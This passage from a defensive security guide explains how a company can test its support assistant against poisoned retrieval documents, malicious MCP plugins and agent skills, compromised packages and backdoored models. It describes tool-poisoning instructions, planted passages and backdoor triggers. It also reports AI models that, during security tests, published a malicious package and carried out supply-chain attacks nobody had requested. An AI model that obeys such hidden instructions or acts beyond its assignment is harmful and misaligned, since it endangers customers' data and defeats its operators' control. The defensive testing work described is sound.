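| False answers, filter off | 88 | 63 | 60 |
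| False answers, filter on | 12 | 41 | 54 |

The filter looks effective in the first column, where it prevents 76 of 88 false answers, but in the third it prevents only 6 of 60, which may be due to chance. If it corrected 12 false answers and introduced 6 new ones, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in four. Copying the question into the planted passages helps the attacker at both retrieval and answering. Without the copied question, the retriever picks far fewer planted passages. With the filter off, the assistant also gives the false answer to only 75% of the questions for which a planted passage was retrieved, compared with 90% when the passages include the question. One likely reason is that more genuine passages stay in the top five.

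The unchanged copy shows how often the assistant gives the attacker's answer when nothing has been planted. In Dahal and Xiong's test, 17 of 100 HotpotQA replies contained that answer before anyone had added a passage. The true passages show whether the filter is reacting to falsehood or just to new text about a popular question. If it also removes half of the true passages, it will block the company's next policy change. Kumar and Sahaym's study did not test how well filters separate planted passages from legitimate corrections, so the company cannot learn this from their figures.

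The five passages about each question are not independent tests, so the tester should calculate margins of error from the 100 questions rather than the 500 passages. For the 54 false answers in the last column, the true rate could be from about 44% to 64%. She should also compare the two halves of the question set, because the attack will probably succeed more often where only one or two genuine pages contain the answer. That would show the company where to add pages.

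Next, she repeats the test with only one of the five planted passages per question. Then she replaces the false facts with a harmless instruction, such as to end the reply with "marigold" or to look up an invented customer, and records how often the assistant obeys, including any calls to the imitation plugins. For the last run, she plants documents meant to cause a refusal and counts the questions that the assistant answers in the unchanged copy but refuses here. She also needs to count refusals in every earlier run, because a filter that stops false answers by making the assistant refuse still leaves those questions unanswered.

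### The daily cost of a filter

The unchanged copy provides only 500 genuine passages, too few to measure the false-positive rate precisely. If the filter removes 5 of them, the rate could be from about 0.4% to 2.3%. The company can get a much more precise estimate by replaying a full day of real questions through the copy.

Suppose the assistant answers 10,000 questions a day and retrieves five passages for each, or 50,000 passages in total. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% would remove about 500 good passages a day. If it removed them at random, about 490 questions would lose at least one. Kumar and Sahaym measured a false-positive rate of 6.5% for RAGuard on PoisonedRAG's original passages. At that rate, the filter would remove 3,250 good passages a day.

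Many of these losses would do no harm, because the other four passages often contain the same answer, and the retriever can also replace a removed passage with its sixth choice. But the filter may remove the same page every time a customer asks about it, because its mistakes are not random. The tester should therefore sort the removed passages by document. If the 500 come from 60 pages, staff can review those pages in an afternoon and exempt the good ones, as long as any later edit cancels the exemption. They should look first for pages that are the only source of an answer, such as the page on error E17. If the filter removes that page, every customer with that fault gets a worse answer, even when there is no attack.

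## Checking plugins, agent skills and software packages

The company ranked plugins first for testing because a malicious plugin can change what the support assistant writes, as a planted document can, and also run its own code with whatever access the company gave it. A plugin consists of code, permissions, and text that the model reads, and each can do harm on its own. The code can steal a password, the text can mislead the model, and broad permissions can let anyone who later takes over an honest plugin empty the customer database.

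### MCP servers and agent skills

An MCP server supplies the model with text even before the model uses a tool. For the account-lookup plugin, the steps are:

1. When the assistant starts, its software connects to the server and requests a list of tools.
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary English, and the inputs it needs. One tool is `find_account`, which needs a customer number.
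3. The software adds this text to the model's input.
4. When the model requests an account, the software passes the request to the server and adds the reply to the model's input.

The model reads the descriptions in every conversation, even if it never uses the tools.

An agent skill keeps its instructions in a file called SKILL.md. The agent loads the full file when the skill's short description seems relevant to a task. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) collected 67,453 skills and found code files in only about 10% of them. A skill without code can still be dangerous, because its text can direct the agent to run commands or send files. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, points out that a skill has the same permissions as the agent, so a malicious skill can act through every account the agent is logged in to.

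### Instructions in tool descriptions

Staff often see only a tool's name, while the model receives the whole description, so an attacker can hide instructions for the model there. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. For example, the description of the ticket-updating tool could require every update to include the customer's full account record. The model might then fetch the record with the account-lookup plugin and pass it to the ticket-updating tool, even though the code of both plugins is harmless.

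Studies disagree about how common tool poisoning is. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported it in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found none in 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry, where a rate of 5.5% would have meant about 790. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found between one and nine servers with suspicious tool text in each of four other registries.

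Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each scanner counts as poisoning. Kraishan's scanner looked for blatant instructions, such as one to hide an action from the user, and would miss a disguised one. A broad definition can include careless writing. One example in *A First Look* is an email tool whose description directs the model to a second tool for clearing the inbox. This could confuse a model but is probably not an attack. Blatant poisoning seems to be rare in public registries, but with only three plugins, the company can read every description anyway.

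Malicious skills depend much more on text than on code. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills and identified 632 dangerous features in them. The instruction files contained 84.2% of those features, and the code contained 8.5%.

### Updates, impersonated names and invented names

A plugin that is harmless when a company approves it can become malicious with an update a week later. In September 2025 researchers found a backdoor in postmark-mcp, a package that let assistants send email. *MCP Security 2026*, published by mcp.directory, lists the case as a supply-chain attack. The package's first 15 versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. A company that had carefully tested version 1.0.15 and then accepted updates automatically would have installed the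 backdoor.

Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the MCP registry. Of these, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. About nine in ten of that group had reworded their general description, which is usually harmless. More worryingly, 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but the protocol does not notify existing users when a server moves. The registry also keeps no record of tool descriptions, so nobody can use it to check whether the text the model reads has changed.

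Attackers also imitate names. The security company Koi found 29 malicious skills on ClawHub, a skill marketplace, with names resembling that of ClawHub's own installation tool, such as "clawhubb". An attacker can sometimes take over the exact name instead, as with deleted model accounts. Some marketplaces link to skills in repositories on GitHub, a site where developers publish code, instead of hosting them, and a repository's owner may rename or abandon the account. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found seven repositories that an attacker could have taken over in this way. Marketplaces listed 121 skills from them, including one with 2,032 downloads.

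Attackers can also use package names that coding models invent. If a model repeatedly recommends the same nonexistent package, an attacker can register the name and wait for someone to follow the recommendation. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) examined 576,000 code samples written by 16 models and found that 19.7% of the packages they recommended did not exist. The rate averaged about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. When the researchers repeated some of the prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time, so an attacker could predict them. Those models are now old, and newer ones may invent fewer names.

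If a package fails to install, its name may be invented, but a successful installation shows only that somebody has registered the name. Before installing any package that a model recommends, developers should therefore look it up, starting from the documentation of the project it supposedly belongs to.

### The malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub distributes skills for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, often with access to their email and files. In its first report, in February 2026, Koi said it had used an OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills then on the site. It identified 341 malicious skills, and a researcher validated every finding.

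Of these, 335 appeared to come from one campaign. They posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers, automatic updaters and similar tools. To follow their instructions, the user first had to install a "prerequisite", which was malware. On Windows, it came in a password-protected archive to stop antivirus software from scanning it. On a Mac, the user had to paste in a command that downloaded a password-stealing program.

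The other six used different methods. Two contained working code for searching a betting market, with a backdoor around line 180 that ran whenever the agent did a search. Koi suggests that the attacker expected reviewers to focus on the installation steps. Another skill, presented as a weather tool, sent the agent's configuration file to an outside site.

| Count | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Basis |
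|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first report | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 (11.9%) | audit, with each finding checked by a researcher |
| Koi, by 16 February 2026 | over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 (about 7.7%) | continued scanning |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 in two other registries | 157 (0.16%) | suspicious behaviour in a trial run, confirmed by two reviewers |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May 2026 | 67,453 on ClawHub | 206 (0.3%) | the marketplace's automated verdict |

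These shares are hard to compare because the marketplaces, dates and standards of proof differ. They also depend heavily on how many copies one attacker uploads. A single campaign accounted for nearly all of Koi's first count, and a single publisher for 54.1% of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious. The shares do not measure the chance that a carefully chosen skill is malicious.

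### How far to trust a scanner

*Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing scanners rate 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, so the company might have no plugins left if it rejected every one that any scanner flagged. When people checked a sample of the alerts, fewer than half were real.

Scanners often flag careless code as malicious. VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) used a language model to check that many projects for signs of deliberate malice, and the model flagged 1,408. Some of these were security researchers' demonstrations or tiny practice programs without basic protections, which the model had classified as malicious on the grounds that no sensible developer could have written such code by accident.

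Accuracy also depends on what the scanner is looking for. Kraishan checked 294 of his scanner's findings by hand and judged 165 (56%) real. For dependencies without a fixed version, which a program can recognise from the text alone, 39 of 42 findings were real. For command injection, in which outside text can end up in an operating-system command, only 7 of 42 were real, because the scanner could not trace what the code did with the text. Most of the real findings were weaknesses that an attacker might exploit, not evidence of tampering.

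Scanners also miss many attacks. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) created 120 malicious servers of 12 kinds, and a scanner called mcp-scan detected four. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's MCP scanner on servers that researchers had tampered with. Its pattern rules flagged 15.9% of the sessions in which a server misbehaved and 16.3% of the other sessions, so an alarm did not help identify misbehaviour. The scanner examined only the list of tools, so it missed both code changes and reworded instructions.

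Scanners rarely agree on which skills to flag. Holzbauer and colleagues ran five scanners on 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33. The researchers then had a language model compare 2,887 flagged skills with the projects they came from, and only 15 still looked suspicious. The project can explain code that looks suspicious on its own, such as code that reads passwords in a password manager. However, the researchers warn that an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill. Their manual check covered only the 18 repositories that reviewers could inspect. The reviewers judged all 18 harmless, but a sample that small is still compatible with up to 15% being malicious.

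Requiring several scanners to agree would reduce false alarms but miss many attacks, because scanners examine different things. In the data from Koc and colleagues, VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and permissions, flagged 14. ClawHub's verdicts drew on both scanners, so these counts are not independent measurements of their accuracy. Several of the researchers work for NVIDIA or the foundation behind OpenClaw.

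Human reviewers also have difficulty, and in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), they could not reach a verdict on 121 of the 359 flagged skills they reviewed. The company has only three plugins, so it can read the code of all of them and look more closely at any that raise an alarm.

### Compromised packages

Most of the code a plugin runs usually comes from other people's packages. The account-lookup plugin depends on 41 such packages, and an attacker who compromises one can reach every product that uses that package.

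In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software. The code ran during installation and used AI coding assistants already on the victim's computer to help find passwords and keys. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface. One version included a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware could run even in programs that never used LiteLLM. The maintainers believed the attackers got in through a compromised security scanner in their release process, so a team should check its scanners as carefully as its other software. The TanStack attack of May 2026 also started inside the project's build system.

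AI agents have also begun to carry out such attacks. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. Its Mythos 5 model published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and the package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute later tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates come from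 a simulation without the usual safeguards, so they don't show how often the public version would do this.

### Testing the account-lookup plugin

The company is running version 2.3.1 of the account-lookup plugin but has tested only version 2.3.0, so it should go back to 2.3.0 while it tests the new one. The details of the test below are invented.

The tester first verifies the publisher. She starts from the website named in the company's contract with the two-person firm, follows its link to the package, and checks that the same account published both versions. She also asks her usual contact at the firm whether it released 2.3.1, because an attacker with a stolen password could have published it from the genuine account. Popularity can't replace these checks, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses in its code.

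She then compares the dependency lists and finds that version 2.3.1 has 41 dependencies, one more than version 2.3.0. The new one is a caching library that appeared nine days before the release and has no public source code. The firm's developer says a coding assistant recommended it. This is reason enough to ask the firm to remove the library, but the tester continues to investigate to find out what it does.

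Next the tester pins the plugin and all 41 dependencies with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of each. The installer must reject any package that is missing from the list or has a different hash. A rule such as "2.3 or later" would let in new versions that nobody had checked. She downloads the packages without installing them, because installation can run code. Pinning also keeps out security fixes, so someone has to review new versions regularly. For ordinary updates, the company can wait a week, which gives other users time to discover a malicious release.

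The tester reads the changes between the two versions in the published packages, because the code in the public repository can differ. She reads the new library in full and scans the other dependencies. She looks for code that starts programs, opens connections, reads passwords or decodes hidden text. She has to read the ordinary functions as well as the installation scripts, as the ClawHub backdoor showed. In the caching library she finds a long block of encoded text with no obvious purpose.

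To read the tool descriptions, she starts the server on an isolated machine, because any malicious start-up code will run before she sees them. She saves the complete list that the server returns and opens it in an editor that displays invisible characters. The description of `find_account` should explain what the tool does and which inputs it needs. There is no good reason for it to mention other tools or include instructions for the model to keep something from the customer.

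She then compares the plugin's permissions with what its task requires:

| | What the plugin has | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data | every field of any account | orders and delivery status of the customer in the conversation |
| Network | any address | the customer database |
| Files | the whole disk of its machine | its own folder |
| Passwords and keys | everything stored in the server's settings | one database login that can only read |

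The company has to enforce the narrower limits outside the plugin, through the database, the firewall and the operating system. VirusTotal warns that a server can still write files even when its own description lists it as read-only. Suppose the company has 300,000 customers and 200 of them write in each day. If the plugin can read only the records of customers who write in that day, a malicious one could steal about 200 records a day instead of all 300,000 in one night.

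### Running the plugin in isolation

The tester now installs version 2.3.1 on a temporary virtual machine with a database of invented customers. She puts decoy credentials, which are fake passwords and keys, where a thief would look. As in the trial load of a model file, software outside the virtual machine records what the plugin does. A simulated internet answers the plugin's connections, because some malware does nothing if it cannot connect.

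The tester uses each tool through the assistant, with imitation versions of the other plugins. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which tests skills in a similar way, uses prompts that match each skill's advertised purpose, so that the agent has a reason to use it. For this plugin, she could ask, "Has order 8812 shipped?" If the assistant looks up the order and then tries to email the account record to someone, the plugin's text may have caused it to do so. She repeats the question without the plugin's text to see whether the assistant still tries to send the email.

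*MalSkillBench* counts a skill as malicious whether the agent follows its hidden instruction or detects it and refuses. The company should do the same, because a different model might follow it. *MalSkillBench* excludes traffic to the agent's own model provider, but the company should log that traffic too, since stolen data could leave by that route.

The results for version 2.3.1 might look like this:

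| Trial | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 40 | connects only to the database |
| The same questions, with the clock 90 days ahead | 40 | connects only to the database |
| Continuous use over a weekend | 3,000 | after request 1,200, tries to send the decoy database login to an unknown address |

The company rejects the version, which would have passed a short trial. Even a trial of 3,000 requests can miss malicious code. It has about a 95% chance of revealing code that runs at random on one request in 1,000, but no chance of revealing code that waits for the 5,000th request. The firewall and the logging should therefore stay in place after launch.

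A colleague can test the procedure by preparing copies of version 2.3.0 with harmless changes. In one copy, the description asks the model to add a made-up reference number to every request. Another sends a decoy key to the company's own test server on the 50th request. A third has one changed byte in a dependency. The tester should catch the first by reading the description, the second by running the plugin, and the third by checking the hashes.

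She repeats the whole procedure for every update. Most updates change little, so reading the differences may take an hour. Software can also compare the list of tools with the approved copy each time the assistant connects, and refuse to start if even one word has changed.

### What static and dynamic tests miss

Static testing examines a plugin's code and text without running it, and dynamic testing observes what it does when it runs. They miss different things:

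| Malicious behaviour | Static testing | Dynamic testing |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in a tool description | finds it if someone reads the full text | finds it only if the model reacts to it |
| Theft of a password on every request | usually finds it, unless the code is disguised | finds it if there is a suitable decoy |
| Code that the plugin downloads later | finds the download step but not the later code | shows only what arrives during the trial |
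| An action on a certain date or for a certain customer | may find the condition | misses it unless the trial meets the condition |
| A fake prerequisite that a person must install | finds it easily | misses it unless the tester follows the instructions |

Liu and colleagues used both methods on their 98,380 skills. They first used static patterns and a language model to narrow the collection to 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container with decoy keys, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two reviewers confirmed that 157 of these were malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools, such as credential managers, so dynamic testing also produced many false alarms.

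To estimate what the trial runs had missed, the researchers reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed candidates. Of these, 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session to work. At that rate, the trials missed about 80 malicious skills among all the unconfirmed candidates, about half as many as they found. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not activated within 60 seconds. Nobody has shown that those skills were malicious, but the trials could not rule it out.

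Combining the methods has worked better for finding accidental flaws. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) traces how outside input moves through a server's code, then runs the server to confirm that the input can do damage. It missed 10 of 130 vulnerable servers and raised no false alarms on 130 others. Malicious code is harder to test for because its author can program it to delay its attack.

### Plugins on someone else's server

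If the account-lookup plugin ran on the firm's own server, the company could not read its code, pin its version or record which files it opened. Remote servers also come and go quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of MCP servers reachable from the internet, measured 41.6% turnover in three days.

The company can still pin the server's address and its list of tools, and stop using the plugin if either changes. Kraishan recommends such pinning to anyone who connects to these servers. But the code could change while both stay the same, so limiting what the company sends is the most useful protection. The company can look up the order itself and send the remote plugin only the order number and the question, instead of giving it a login to the customer database.

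Decoys can reveal some misuse that the company cannot observe directly. For example, the company can invent 20 customers, give each an email address that it shares only with the plugin, and mention them in occasional requests. If a stranger writes to one of those addresses, someone has probably leaked or sold the data. If nobody writes, the plugin's operator may still have copied the data. If a plugin will read every customer's account, the company should therefore prefer one that it can run on its own machines.

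## What to do when a check fails

The account-lookup plugin failed its trial by trying to send a database login to an unknown address, so the company could reject it at once. Most alarms are less clear. At the middle threshold in the ticket example, only 8% of the flagged tickets were poisoned. But waiting for proof could leave a malicious item in use. The company should therefore start with a step it can easily reverse, such as hiding a document from the retriever or switching off a plugin, and then investigate.

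### Confirming an alarm

Staff should first save the suspect item exactly as it is, with its hash and the logs of when it arrived and what used it, because a web page may change within the hour and a hub may delete a malicious model. For a wrong answer, they should also save the customer's question, the five retrieved passages in order, and the model's version and settings.

The next step is to reproduce the result. A model's answers vary, so one repeat is not enough. Suppose the assistant told a customer that she had 60 days to return a kettle. Staff can replay the saved input 20 times with the suspect passage and 20 times without it. If "60 days" appears 14 times with the passage and once without it, the passage is almost certainly responsible. If staff cannot reproduce a plugin's suspicious behaviour, that is weaker evidence that the plugin is safe, because malicious code may act only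 on certain dates.

A second test helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. An alarm multiplies the odds that an item is malicious by the test's catch rate divided by its false-positive rate. If a ticket has been flagged at the middle threshold, an alarm from an independent test with the same error rates raises the chance that the ticket is malicious from 8% to about 89%. If the second test always makes the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 8%. So after a phrase count raises an alarm, staff should compare the reply with company policy rather than run another phrase count.

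They should also look for harmless causes:

| Alarm | Possible harmless cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A web page's hash has changed | A new date or advertisement | Compare the main text and the domain's owner with the saved record |
| A model file's hash does not match | An interrupted download | Download the pinned revision again on another machine |
| A phrase makes the assistant misbehave | A shortcut the model learned naturally | Try the phrase on the base model and on unrelated models |
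| The assistant gives a false answer | An outdated page, or the model's own mistake | Replay the question without the suspect page, then with no documents |
| A plugin contacts a new address | Crash reports, or a new hosting firm | Read what it sends, then ask the usual contact at the supplier |

An item can be unsafe to keep even if nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to exploit triggers a model learned naturally, just as they exploit planted ones. If someone did plant the item, the company also has to search for other items from the same person.

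### Removing a bad document

After deleting a planted page from the index, staff should search for copies by hash and by similar wording, and review everything else from the same account or domain. They can use the logs to find the answers the assistant wrote with the page in its input, clear saved copies of those answers, delete notes in the assistant's memory that came from the page, and correct what customers were told.

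A clean-up can easily miss old tickets. If the assistant told a customer that she had 60 days, a summary of that ticket may now be in the index and the ticket itself may be in the next training set, so the false answer could remain after the page that caused it is removed. After the clean-up, a tester should ask the original question in several wordings and search the index, the saved answers and the assistant's memory for the false statement.

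### Tracing an answer to its documents

Staff can test five passages by hand, but an attacker may have planted others that ranked just below them. RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced, starts from a customer's question and the wrong answer:

1. Retrieve the five closest passages.
2. Ask a language model whether each passage tries to induce the wrong answer, whatever the truth is.
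3. Set aside the passages that do, and retrieve replacements.
4. Stop when five passages have passed.

In the researchers' tests of three attacks on three datasets, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of harmless ones. The judging model doesn't check whether a passage is true, so it would also flag a page that gives last year's return period by mistake. A person therefore has to decide whether anyone meant to deceive.

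The RAGForensics paper also proposes testing for false alarms by removing the flagged passages and asking the question again. If the wrong answer remains, the paper concludes that no attack caused it. This conclusion could be wrong, because the answer would also remain if RAGForensics had missed a planted passage.

A later paper by largely the same group, *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), tested it on four attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer. On two datasets it missed 54% to 87% of the planted passages, apparently because instructions in those passages misled the judging model.

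Their replacement, RAGOrigin, first decides how far down the ranking to look. It gives the model the top five passages, then the next five, and so on, until only half of the groups tested produce the wrong answer. If the first group produces it and the second does not, the search stops at ten passages. Each passage then gets the average of three standardised scores:

- how close its vector is to the question's
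- how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the passage
- how likely that model is to give the wrong answer after reading it

RAGOrigin uses the k-means algorithm to split the passages into two clusters by score, then flags the higher-scoring cluster. Across nine attacks and five datasets, RAGOrigin missed fewer than 1% of planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless ones. Removing the flagged passages cut the success rate of every attack to 1% or less. But k-means always returns two clusters, so RAGOrigin will flag some passages even if none were planted. Staff therefore first need separate evidence that a document caused the wrong answer. The main tests also used five planted passages per question, so they are weak evidence of how well RAGOrigin detects a single planted passage.

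TRACE, a token-influence method from June 2026, does not need to know the wrong answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measure how strongly each token in the retrieved passages affects the chance that the model will begin its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". If xᵢ is the vector for token i and y is that opening,

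influence of token i = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖, with the gradient taken over xᵢ

In its balanced setting, TRACE collects influential words and phrases that recur in at least four of the five passages. It then repeats the calculation with each phrase in place of the opening, and raises an alarm if the same influential tokens recur in at least three passages. The alarm doesn't identify which of the five passages were planted, so staff still have to find them. Staff can start by searching for the recurring tokens, which included part of the attacker's answer in about 81% of attacks.

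| Method and test | What it flags | Attacks or planted passages missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics, first tests | Single passages | Up to 3.2% | Up to 2.7% |
| RAGForensics, attacks that cause refusals | Single passages | 54% to 87% | Up to 4% |
| RAGOrigin | Single passages | Under 1% | Up to 3% |
| TRACE, balanced setting | A set of five passages | 12% | 13% |

TRACE's false-positive rate rose to 39% on 17 sets in which at least three harmless passages supported the same correct answer, as a company's help pages often do. Even at 13%, it would raise about 1,300 false alarms on 10,000 ordinary questions a day, and the researchers recommend it only for a first screening. It may also miss a single planted passage, because it needs several that share an answer.

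*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) traces an answer to a stretch of text within a passage. Its method, RAGCharacter, records the model's full input for each answer. When someone reports a bad answer, it masks parts of the retrieved text and replays the run to see which parts affect the answer. This could show that one sentence in an otherwise good manual is false, but only if the company has kept those records.

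### When a file or plugin has run code

The rejected plugin, version 2.3.1, was already running in the live assistant before the trial. In the trial, it tried to send the login after 1,200 requests, and it had probably already passed that number in the live assistant. Going back to version 2.3.0 stops the malicious code but does not recover a stolen password. The company should assume that everything the plugin could read has been stolen.

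1. Disconnect the machine from the network, and copy its memory and disk before switching it off.
2. From a different machine, cancel every password, key and access token the plugin could read. End open sessions as well, because some stay valid after a password changes.
3. Search the logs of the database and other services for any use of those credentials since the company installed version 2.3.1.
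4. Look for anything an intruder could have left behind, such as new accounts, scheduled jobs or mail-forwarding rules.
5. Erase the machine, rebuild it from installation files with known hashes, and only then give it new credentials.

If a plugin that failed a check has already run on a machine, the company should rebuild the machine as well as uninstall the plugin, because the plugin's code may have installed something else. It should change passwords only after the rebuild, since malware on the old machine could steal the new ones too. If the machine held the key that signs approved models, the company should replace the key and re-sign only files whose hashes match a copy of the registry kept elsewhere.

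The company must also find out whether the plugin copied customer records. In the European Union, it normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator.

The same steps apply to a model file that ran code on an ordinary machine. If the code ran only in a temporary virtual machine with no network connection or passwords, and did not escape, deleting that virtual machine is enough.

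### Retraining from a clean checkpoint

If the assistant has already trained on malicious tickets, the surest remedy is to restore a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before training reached the first of them. The company then has to repeat all later training without those tickets.

Training software usually shuffles its examples, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run has probably already been trained on some of the malicious ones. If 50 malicious tickets are scattered among 50,000, the first will appear on average about 2% of the way through. The last clean checkpoint will therefore usually be the base model or one very close to it.

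Checkpoints between rounds of training save much more. Suppose the company trains last month's assistant further on each month's new tickets, and after the September round it discovers malicious tickets in the March batch. It has to repeat seven rounds if it kept February's weights, but has to start again from the base model if it kept only the latest weights. Each copy takes up 16 gigabytes, so two years of monthly copies would need only 384 gigabytes. The company also needs the tickets and signed manifest from each round to find out when the malicious tickets first entered and to repeat the later rounds.

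If the backdoor is in the base model, the company cannot itself retrain the model from web text, but it can switch to a different base model and repeat its own fine-tuning.

### Removing a backdoor without retraining

A developer that has spent months training a model has a stronger reason to try to repair it. The simplest method is clean fine-tuning, which means training the model further on harmless examples in the hope that it forgets the backdoor. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), a short run of clean training left the backdoors working as well as before. A more drastic method from the TrojAI programme trains a model on randomly labelled examples until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task.

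Pruning switches off the parts of the network that the backdoor seems to use. DeCNIP, the method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, searches for tokens that make the model process harmful requests as if they were harmless. It then finds the neurons involved and removes about 0.1% of all neurons. Across six models, the paper reports that DeCNIP reduced attack success by more than 95% in relative terms and preserved 97% of normal performance. A 95% reduction would cut a success rate of 80% to 4%, but an attacker who could try 25 times would still have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The search relies on harmful requests, so it may not find a backdoor that makes the model give a false return period.

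Pruning can also harm a clean model after a false alarm. In a TrojAI test on image classifiers, simple weight pruning left classifiers that had never had a backdoor with only 51% accuracy. In the backdoored classifiers, triggers still worked 24% of the time after pruning.

Unlearning trains the model to ignore a trigger. Bouger and colleagues built models with up to eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. They removed a backdoor by training the model for 20 steps on ordinary text in which 1% of the samples, about 200, contained the trigger followed by a normal continuation. Unlearning one backdoor sometimes suppressed others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French.

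The researchers suggest that a developer could plant its own backdoors and later remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. However, backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", largely survived the removal of other kinds. Microsoft's scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies, so combining the two methods might help.

Latent adversarial training tries to do without the trigger. A trigger works by changing the model's activations. The trainer therefore looks for a small change δ to the activations h that makes the bad behaviour most likely, then adjusts the weights θ so that the model behaves well despite it:

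minimise over θ the maximum, over all δ no larger than ε, of L(h + δ)

Here L measures how far the model's answer is from the desired one. In 2024 Sheshadri and colleagues reported that this method improved backdoor removal when the trainer did not know the trigger. The trainer still has to know what bad behaviour to look for, and the real trigger may change the activations in a way the search never tries.

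Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance is still an unsolved problem. The methods TrojAI explored can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean. The company can avoid this uncertainty by replacing its base model, which requires another round of fine-tuning and a new set of tests.

### Testing a removal claim

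TrojAI scores a repair with a measure called fidelity. If A is the attack success rate before the repair and A′ the rate afterwards, and M and M′ are the model's scores on an ordinary benchmark,

fidelity = (A − A′)/A × M′/M

For a model without a backdoor, the first part of the score counts as 1, so the score measures only how much damage the repair did. A removal method needs testing on such models too, because some of the models people repair will have been flagged by mistake.

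Whether a backdoor appears to have been removed depends on which triggers the tester uses. Someone other than the person doing the removal should plant several backdoors in a copy of the model and tell that person only one trigger. The tester then tries every trigger, in different positions and in partial or altered forms. In the DeCNIP study, one backdoor in a Llama model worked on 33 of 50 requests with the trigger at the start but only 9 of 50 with it at the end. A tester who tried the trigger only at the end could mistake the lower rate for a successful repair.

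The results might look like this, with invented figures and a benchmark score that falls from 60 to 58.8:

| Trigger | Worked before | Worked after | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up phrase the remover knew, at the start | 98% | 0% | 0.98 |
| The same phrase at the end | 90% | 18% | 0.78 |
| A second made-up phrase, kept secret | 97% | 29% | 0.69 |
| A topic, kept secret | 88% | 85% | 0.03 |

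Reporting only the first row would make the repair look almost perfect. Even if that row comes from 300 attempts, it shows only that the known phrase now works less than 1% of the time in that position. The tester should repeat the trial on the compressed copy that customers will use, and again after the next round of fine-tuning. The secret triggers give a better idea of how the repair would affect an unknown backdoor, but only if that backdoor resembles them.

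### Choosing a response

The company needs the least evidence to quarantine a suspect item, because it can undo a quarantine within minutes. It needs much more evidence to keep using the item.

| Decision | Example | Evidence needed to choose it | Evidence needed to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | A changed web page, or a model file with the wrong hash | One credible alarm | A harmless cause that explains the alarm, and a pass on an unlike test |
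| Roll back | Plugin version 2.3.1, or an edited returns policy | A recorded earlier version that passed its tests and predates the change | The earlier version passes again; if code ran, the company has also replaced credentials and rebuilt machines |
| Retrain, on a new base model if necessary | Malicious tickets in the assistant's training set | Confirmed tickets, and either a bad effect in trial models or too little testing to rule one out | A clean starting checkpoint, a fresh search of the tickets, and no success with the known trigger in 300 attempts |
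| Accept with monitoring | An odd phrase that makes the assistant reply in capital letters | A reproduced and harmless effect, no sign of other planted items, and plugin permissions that limit the damage | A named person reviews the logs, and the acceptance expires on a set date or when the behaviour changes |
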